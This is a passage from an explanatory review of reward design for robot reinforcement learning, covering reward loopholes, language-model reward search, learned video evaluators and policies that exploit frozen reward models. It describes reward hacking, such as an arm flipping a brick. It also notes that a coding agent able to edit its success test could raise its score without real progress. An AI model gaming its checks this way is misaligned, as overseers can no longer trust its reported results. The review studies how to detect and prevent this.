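| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Only hungry | 0 | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. Under the resulting reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

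Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent at the water is always hungry but usually not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 on most steps. If it becomes thirsty on one step in ten and loses 1 before it drinks again, it averages

0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step

or about 4.8 over 28 steps. In the same time, it could walk nine steps to the food, eat for ten steps and walk nine steps back. With luck, it stays free of thirst on the way out and becomes thirsty only after the meal:

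9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7

Even if the agent reaches the food before it becomes thirsty, the trip earns less reward than staying at the water, and the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there in time. On the task metric, the successful trip would score 10 and staying would score 0.

The participant's preference for avoiding thirst over hunger also contradicts the task metric, but the −0.35 hardly matters because a thirsty agent cannot eat and so is hungry again one step later. The damage comes from the reward of 0.3, which the agent can collect at nearly every step while staying in place, and from the penalty of −1.0 on each step of the walk back.

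Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts rated how good each state was in this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent can visit some states more often than others. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water. The same participant still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which fails for that reason when the food is far away.

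The experts combined several strategies in their trial and error, ranging from guessing to careful diagnosis. Some picked values at random, while others relied on intuition, tested hypotheses or followed folklore, such as the claim that the scale of the reward is important. Half of them identified a specific fault at least once before changing the reward.

All of this evidence comes from one grid and one task. The reward has four numbers and no terms for location, which leaves less room for shaping and overfitting than a robot reward with 14 terms. But a robotics team has weeks instead of an hour, and its members may know their machine well. The percentages are therefore not an estimate of how often robot rewards fail. The mistake still carries over to robots, because a robot's return is also a sum. A quadruped with a large survival bonus can earn more by standing still than by attempting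 to walk, for the same reason that the agent stays at the water.

### Reward hacking

When an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues think both terms unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward, and they prefer to call the flaw a loophole. The bicycle that circled its starting point exploited a loophole, and robot arms have exploited others.

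*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for stacking alone taught it nothing, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1.00 |

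The arm was meant to receive the second reward when the brick was 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that it had to grasp the brick to raise it that high. But in one version, the software measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over without lifting it.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top. Its account describes a reward for height, while the original paper lists a fixed reward of 0.25 above the 3 cm threshold, but flipping the brick earns the reward in both versions.

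Flipping the brick may not have been the best policy under that reward. If stacking was worth 1.00 per step, as in the published version, an arm that stacked the brick early would have earned far more. In a test episode of 150 steps, a flipped brick could earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, while the arms that reliably stacked the bricks earned over 100. But flipping is much easier to discover than grasping and stacking, and an arm that has discovered it already receives a steady reward. A designer who checks only which behaviour would earn the most can therefore miss a loophole that the algorithm is likely to find first.

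The researchers ran into two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They later avoided the intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along the path of an already trained controller. With these easier starts, the arm learned from the stacking reward alone, in less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots.

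Trial and error usually catches a loophole as visible as a flipped brick. For subtler cases, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the suspicious run with that of a minimally edited run without the bad behaviour. If the run with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. In the Lego task, the designer could compare a run in which the robot flips the brick with one in which it leaves the brick untouched.

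### When trial and error is acceptable

Knox and colleagues object in principle to tuning rewards by trial and error because a reward function defines the problem, and a designer shouldn't change the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept it in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution. A designer may also revise the true reward after learning something new about the task from watching a robot, as long as the revision only reflects what the designer learned.

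Suppose a team trains a robot arm to put glasses on a shelf and notices that it bangs them down. The team can legitimately add a penalty for hard impacts, because it has discovered an outcome it cares about. Lowering the penalty for breakages just to speed up learning would not be legitimate, because the team still objects to broken glass as much as before. The team could, however, start with a low penalty and raise it during training, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions.

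Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining two rewards. One defines the task and stays fixed. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, and the designer may tune it freely. A fair comparison of PPO and SAC would then train each algorithm on its own tuned reward but score both on the fixed one. This requires a task metric that the designer trusts. Hungry Thirsty has one, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric is hard to specify for many tasks.

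### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also assume the written reward is wrong somewhere and have the robot allow for that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward only on maps with dirt and grass, so never deliberately chooses a value for lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive into it.

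The method rests on the assumption that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A larger β means more confidence in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

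On the training map, the written reward makes the robot avoid grass. That would be a poor choice by the designer if the true reward favoured grass, so the robot gives such true rewards a low probability. The map contains no lava, so true rewards that differ only in the value of lava explain the designer's choice equally well, and the robot remains uncertain about that value.

It also needs a cautious way to plan. Suppose each step costs 1, and the robot can either take four steps through two squares of lava or make a ten-step detour. It considers three equally likely values for a square of lava:

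| Value of a lava square | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −204 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +100 | +196 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their method with risk-averse planning because a robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, while one that guards against the worst case takes the detour. In simulated grid worlds, their robot avoided lava that a robot following the literal reward drove through. The method also helped against reward hacking. On one map, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on another. The robot following the literal reward went to those squares, while the robot that was uncertain about the reward chose a target that registered on both sensors.

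Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. However, the method relies on the reward producing good behaviour in training, so it cannot help much if the designer overlooks a fault there. It also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. For a walking robot, each of those problems could require a full training run. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may also avoid harmless things, such as a carpet it needs to cross.

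#### One environment at a time

The same idea can make rewards easier to write. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) observed in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that designers often fix a robot's behaviour in one environment and break it in another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then treats each one as evidence about a single true reward. The formula above gives the probability of each written reward given a candidate true reward, and multiplying these probabilities favours candidates that are consistent with all the written rewards.

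Suppose one room contains a table and a vase, and another contains a table and a person. In the first room, the designer only has to balance distance from the vase against distance from the table, and in the second, distance from the person against distance from the table. Combined, the two rewards also give information about how to weigh the person against the vase, although the designer never considered that pair.

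Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing a single reward for all of them. In one experiment, 30 people set reward weights for a robot on five grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Each person used both methods. Across the two experiments, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the true reward a robot loses by not following the best path, by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen.

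The advantage of separate design depends on how well the problem divides. In follow-up tests on grids with five types of terrain, separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of them. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Separate design led to lower regret with three, five, seven and nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five.

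The participants were online workers, not robot engineers. They could see the target path, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like. They could also adjust a slider and simulate the new path without waiting for a policy to train. Ratner and colleagues think their method is useful where testing is slow, because it needs fewer rounds of tuning. That is plausible for reinforcement learning, but they tested the method only with planning algorithms.

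### Scoring a reward before training

A designer can find some mistakes without training a policy by checking whether the reward ranks example runs as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this check into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which uses Kendall's tau to compare a person's ranking of the runs with the reward function's. Unlike EPIC, it does not need a true reward for comparison.

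Their example is a car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

The reward therefore ranks this risky policy above staying parked, but most people would reverse that order. The four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches people's on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

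Like EPIC, the score is unaffected by the scale of the reward, and by exact potential-based shaping if the runs in each comparison start from the same conditions. But every pair counts equally, so the score of 0.67 in the example does not reflect how serious the one disagreement is, which is about whether to accept a crash on one trip in ten. As with EPIC, the sample of runs also has to expose the fault. Comparing staying at the water with a successful trip to distant food would have revealed the problem with the drinking agent's reward, but a set of runs with the food close by might not have.

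In a first test, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty over several rounds. In every round, they could see a ranking of 12 example runs. They chose the function that produced better policies 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. The practitioners also found the task less demanding with the score, which lowered the average workload from 3.19 to 1.96 out of 7. However, Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the same task metric that they used to judge the policies. A real expert's ranking would be less consistent and would take time to produce.

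The follow-up was closer to real reward design. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another group of 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave to the clips, but only six saw the alignment score.

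Policies trained on each participant's final reward landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The difference is large, but it comes from very few people and only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.042). The reported standard error for the five participants without the score is also 20 percentage points, which means one of their rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never.

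The score did little to shorten the process. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. This result led Muslimani and colleagues to try learning the reward directly from people's preferences.

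## Can language models or learned evaluators take over reward design?

Language models can now write and revise reward functions with little human help, and neural networks can learn rewards from examples of good and bad behaviour. Both approaches replace much of the manual work of choosing formulas and weights. People still have to supply the measure of success, the examples or the judgements, and a mistake in any of these can harm the robot's learning as much as a wrong weight.

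### Reward functions written by language models

Automated reward search is older than language models. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto trained an agent under every reward in a fixed set and kept the reward whose agent did best by a separate measure. The rewards differed in the values they assigned to states such as hunger and thirst. Trying every combination works when a reward has only a few numbers to set, but not for a robot reward with 14 terms whose formula must also be chosen.

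Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to decide what to try. Most later systems follow the same loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions as Python programs.
2. Software checks that each program runs.
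3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward function.
4. Software scores each policy with a task metric and records how every reward term changed during training.
5. The language model receives the best reward function with these results and writes the next batch.

In one run of Eureka, the language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the software check, so they could be told apart only by training policies with them. The best reward function produced a policy that succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

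Eureka needs a task metric to pick the best candidate. RDA, a later system, replaces the metric with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model receives frames from a video of each policy and rates how well the robot did the task.

#### Which parts of the loop help?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these methods under equal conditions, and uses it to test six methods on simulated tasks with robot arms, simple moving bodies, assistive robots and humanoids. The same language model wrote the reward functions for every method. Each search had five rounds of eight reward functions and trained 40 policies, except for CARD, which is designed to train very few. A humanoid search took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

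REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward functions in parallel, did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoids. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but by less than the team expected.

They then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
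- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking reward functions by task success
- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end

The other 26 included tips on reward engineering and two features of Eureka: the simulator's source code and feedback on each reward term. Some of these may still help on particular tasks, since effects varied a lot from task to task. The team added five simple choices to RDA, and the resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second overall. That ranking held after they excluded the tasks used for development.

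Later rounds improved the policies less and less. The team thinks this is probably because most of the programs are weighted sums, so the language model mainly adjusts coefficients after the first round, but they did not measure this directly. On seven of ten arm tasks, Eureka did about as well writing 16 reward functions in one batch as spreading them over several rounds with feedback. On three of the harder tasks, a single batch did worst.

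The search also did not rediscover the reward function that came with each benchmark. The EPIC distance between the search's reward functions and the benchmark's own usually stayed about the same or grew slightly over five rounds, and reward functions closer to the benchmark's did not produce better policies. Quite different reward functions can therefore train equally successful robots, at least by the benchmark's measure of success.

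#### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated whether the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced it. For humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero.

Two authors are a small and unrepresentative panel, and many of those humanoids had also failed at the task. Better evidence comes from the nine of 67 learned humanoid policies that earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, all of which the raters judged unnatural. The team also programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The language model's formulas were therefore not the only problem, because the human-written reward used to select them also gave high scores to strange behaviour.

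In another simulation, an assistive robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, which included terms for contact force, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences.

A video judge would have trouble detecting such a fault because force is hard to see. Human completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on arm tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoids. The vision-language judge was least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets a weaker signal as the policies improve.

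### Feedback from video and from real robots

Video can still help a language model find faults that don't show up in a single score. A quadruped rewarded for trotting forward may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs. To catch such faults, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, had a vision-language model watch each trained policy from several angles and describe what was wrong. Their system stores every reward function, policy and description in a tree, so if a revision makes the gait worse, the language model can return to an earlier version and try a different change.

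ROOT came first or second in task performance on all seven simulated tasks tested, which included trotting, cantering and crawling sideways like a crab. On three of the harder gaits, its average accuracy was 51%. Accuracy fell to 11% without the stored history and to 2% without both the history and video feedback. However, each result comes from three test runs of one selected policy, and the team did not repeat the searches to find out how much depended on luck.

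People preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. A panel of vision-language models gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the strongest alternative. However, the panel rated ROOT's trot 4.67 and another method's trot 4.61. On a measure combining survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, ROOT's trot scored 86.8% and the other scored 9.8%. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that the panel's ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination.

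The trot also worked on a physical Unitree Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or one trained with a hand-written reward.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, to improve policies on real robot arms. A person first records a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the success test must be. The agent then writes this test as a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For example, the test for a fastened zip tie uses two camera views to check whether the strap passes through the head.

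The agents also write routines that reset the scene, and people review both these routines and the success test. The test then stays fixed while the agents revise the training code or the policy, because an agent that could edit the test could raise its score without improving the robot.

The system reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as organising pins and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries allowed. If attempts were independent, an arm that succeeded on only 40% of them would also reach 99% with eight retries. The attempts were not independent, because the robot could respond to its previous failure, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill. Still, we can infer little from the 99% figure about how often the first attempt works.

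All three coding agents tested learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction and the movement of the block varied from trial to trial there, which made it harder for an agent to tell whether its latest change had helped. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, though the agents' use of language-model tokens grew faster than the number of robots.

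### Learning a reward from demonstrations and preferences

A designer who cannot write down a good reward may still be able to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour does at least as well as any alternative. Many functions meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good.

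Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice of reward function by assuming that people demonstrate a path with probability proportional to exp(return). It searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Demonstrations of careful driving show which route a person prefers, but they contain little information about whether a crash is ten or a million times worse than a delay.

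People can also compare two runs and choose the better one. The usual method fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the learned return of a run. Training adjusts the reward function until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. If A and B have equal returns, the formula predicts an even split. If A's return is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A's return is higher by 2, 88% of the time.

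Suppose one arm places a glass quickly but roughly, and another places it more slowly and gently. If people choose the gentler run 73% of the time, its return should be about 1 higher than the other run's. With these comparisons, nobody has to specify the trade-off between time and force.

The formula uses only the difference between two returns. If all the clips have the same length, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. If a fall can end the episode, the constant matters and the designer has to set it separately.

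The size of the difference between two learned values reflects how consistently people choose one outcome over the other, not how much they care. If 99% of people prefer an undamaged car to a scratched one, the model puts the two about 4.6 apart. If 99% prefer a scratched car to a wrecked one, the gap is also about 4.6, although the second loss is far greater. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* therefore treats such values as meaningful only for ordering runs similar to those in the training data. To learn how much risk is acceptable, a designer would have to ask people about gambles, as in the indifference tests described earlier.

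### Reward models that judge video

Learning a separate reward for every task still takes many labels. Recent reward models build on large pretrained networks, mostly vision-language models, and can judge many tasks from a video and an instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* sorts its 114 methods by the question that the output answers:

| Question | Example of an output |
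|---|---|
| Did the robot succeed, or will it fail? | RoboReward grades a run from 1 to 5 |
| How far has the task advanced? | ProcVLM lists the remaining actions, then estimates progress from 0 to 1 |
| Which of two states or runs is better? | Robo-Dopamine scores the change between two states from −1 to 1 |
| How much time or future reward remains? | RynnValue predicts the seconds until completion |
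| Several of these at once | Robometer estimates progress, success and preference |

Estimates of progress, chance of success and time remaining are not interchangeable. A robot that drops an object it can easily pick up again has lost progress, but its chance of eventual success may still be high. Two robots equally far through a task can have different amounts of time left if one is slower.

Training data also shapes what these models reward. The easiest way to label progress in a successful demonstration is by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through the video gets a score of 50%. These labels are accurate only when the task advances steadily. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so some developers create examples of failure by playing these videos backwards, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. A reversed video can teach a model that progress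 may fall, but really dropping an object doesn't look like a successful video in reverse.

#### A test on real robot videos

The survey team tested 27 evaluators (19 specialised reward models and 8 general-purpose models) on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos covered 52 tasks and included failures, retries and cases in which the robot undid its own work. Annotators recorded which parts of the task were complete at each moment and whether the camera showed enough to judge them.

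The strongest evaluators ranked finished runs well. Three of them gave the most complete run the highest final score in at least three quarters of cases, while random choice would pick it in fewer than half. For two specialised models and one general-purpose model, the top-scoring tenth of runs contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. A team could use such scores to choose among runs or filter training data.

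Scores during a run were much less reliable. The team compared moments one second apart and checked whether each evaluator detected when the robot lost progress. RoboReward's smaller version detected only 4% of these losses, even though its final scores were good at filtering runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, detected 36% when given two moments at a time, but only a third of the losses it flagged were real. When given the whole sequence, it detected only 24% of the losses, but 74% of those it flagged were real.

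A common test misses this weakness because it measures whether progress scores rise with time in successful videos. A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect result without using the video. When elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed time more closely than the state of the task on most runs. Even a rule that always predicts progress beat half of the specialised models on a combined measure of rises and falls, because about nine in ten changes in the videos were rises.

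Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect because the movement looks successful unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera view was insufficient. When no view showed the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of moments still reported progress.

### When a policy trains on the judge

Ranking a fixed set of videos is easier than supplying a reward, because training searches for behaviour that scores well. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward model stays frozen while the policy improves. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained five policies with Robometer's estimate of success and five with the simulator's exact test.

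| | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Exact test | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Success started at 17.2% and wrong-drawer failures at 14.1%. From the success rate alone, a designer would have concluded that training with Robometer was working. The larger version of RoboReward caused the same problem, so the fault was not specific to Robometer.

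Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the rate drops to 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall rate stays high despite these errors because most failures make little progress and are easy to recognise.

#### Why both outcomes increase

Luo and colleagues' explanation uses a common form of training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In theory, the best policy gives each run its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty.

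Suppose β is 0.5 and every run with the same outcome gets the same score. These scores are invented, but the starting shares are close to those in the experiment.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward model's score | Share after | Exact score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.8 | 35% | 1 | 60% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.7 | 23% | 0 | 7% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 42% | 0 | 33% |

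The reward model correctly scores the right drawer above the wrong one, but training makes both more common because both score far above the other failures they replace. A reward model must therefore both rank success first and score failures like choosing the wrong drawer low compared with what the untrained policy usually does.

Researchers can check before training whether it will make an error more common. The team collected runs from the initial policy on a second task, stacking a red cube with a decoy nearby, and predicted which of three arrangements would have this problem. In the arrangement they flagged, training raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it eliminated the error.

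They also found a fix, which uses software to redraw each run with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place. The reward model then scores the altered images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix needs no extra labels, but it needs software that can redraw the scene, which is easier in a simulator.

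The results held when the team ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and to 10.8% with the repaired reward. The team built the tasks around a tempting wrong object, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs elsewhere, but they show that a rising success rate is weak evidence that a learned reward is sound.

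### What happens to scale, scarcity and comparison?

Language models and learned evaluators take over different parts of reward design, and the designer keeps several choices under both.

| Choice | Reward code from a language model | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and their form | The language model, guided by the prompt | Training data and labels |
| Weights | The language model, then the score that picks the winner | Implicit in demonstrations, preferences or grades |
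| Meaning of success | Task metric or video judge | Labelled examples and the instruction |
| Ending rules, discount factor and time step | Usually still the designer | Usually still the designer |

#### Scale

If a language model writes a badly scaled reward, the resulting policy will probably do poorly and the search will select another candidate, so the designer no longer has to find the fault by hand. However, the search selects a reward for one learning algorithm, discount factor and training budget. BIRD keeps these fixed for all methods on a given benchmark. Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards changed greatly with such settings, so a team that changes the algorithm may have to run the search again.

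Many learned evaluators return a number between 0 and 1, which prevents very large rewards but does not determine how much the score counts relative to other terms. In the drawer example, halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. The ratio of score to β plays the same role as the ratio of reward to temperature in SAC.

A reward with a learned component can still depend on hand-picked numbers. Robometer's published training recipe adds a per-step penalty to its progress estimate and ends the episode when the predicted chance of success exceeds 0.6. In tests by Luo and colleagues, this threshold ended 89% of runs that opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of runs that opened the right one. Because ending the episode spares the robot further penalties, the threshold can reward opening the wrong drawer.

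#### Scarcity

Language models can write dense rewards for a task whose only natural signal is success, but the search for a good reward can still lack information. If all eight policies in a batch fail every time, the success rate cannot identify the most promising reward. Feedback on individual reward terms or a description of the video can still give the language model information for revising the reward, although BIRD found no clear average benefit from feedback on terms.

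ENPIRE keeps the reward sparse and makes success easier to reach by using reset routines that place the robot just before the hardest part of the task, such as the moment before a pin enters a hole. Curricula that start near the goal use the same idea. In ENPIRE, a coding agent does the setup that a person would otherwise do after every attempt.

A learned progress score supplies reward throughout an episode, but the video tests show that it may keep rising after the robot has lost progress. A safer option is to use the score as the potential in potential-based shaping, alongside a separate, reliable test of success. However, a score that depends on the whole video so far may not meet the conditions for a potential.

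#### Comparison

Neither language models nor learned evaluators find a natural way to weigh speed, force and comfort against each other. When a language model writes the weights, the trade-offs that remain depend on the score used to select the best candidate. In the scratching example, the benchmark's reward allowed a harmful level of force, so nothing in the search ruled it out. Adding "be gentle" to the prompt might change the reward formula, but a rough policy could still be selected if the selection score leaves out force.

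Preferences let people judge the whole result, which suits qualities that are hard to measure, such as a natural gait. But the people giving the labels may disagree. The two BIRD raters agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. A reward trained on both raters' choices would average their judgments, and the designer would not see where they disagreed.

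Both video judges and human raters can miss harms that don't show up in the clips they see. A force sensor, for example, measures pressure on an arm far better than a camera does. ENPIRE keeps some safety limits outside the learned part of the system. If a robot leaves its safe operating range, the episode ends as a failure, however good the rest of the run looks.
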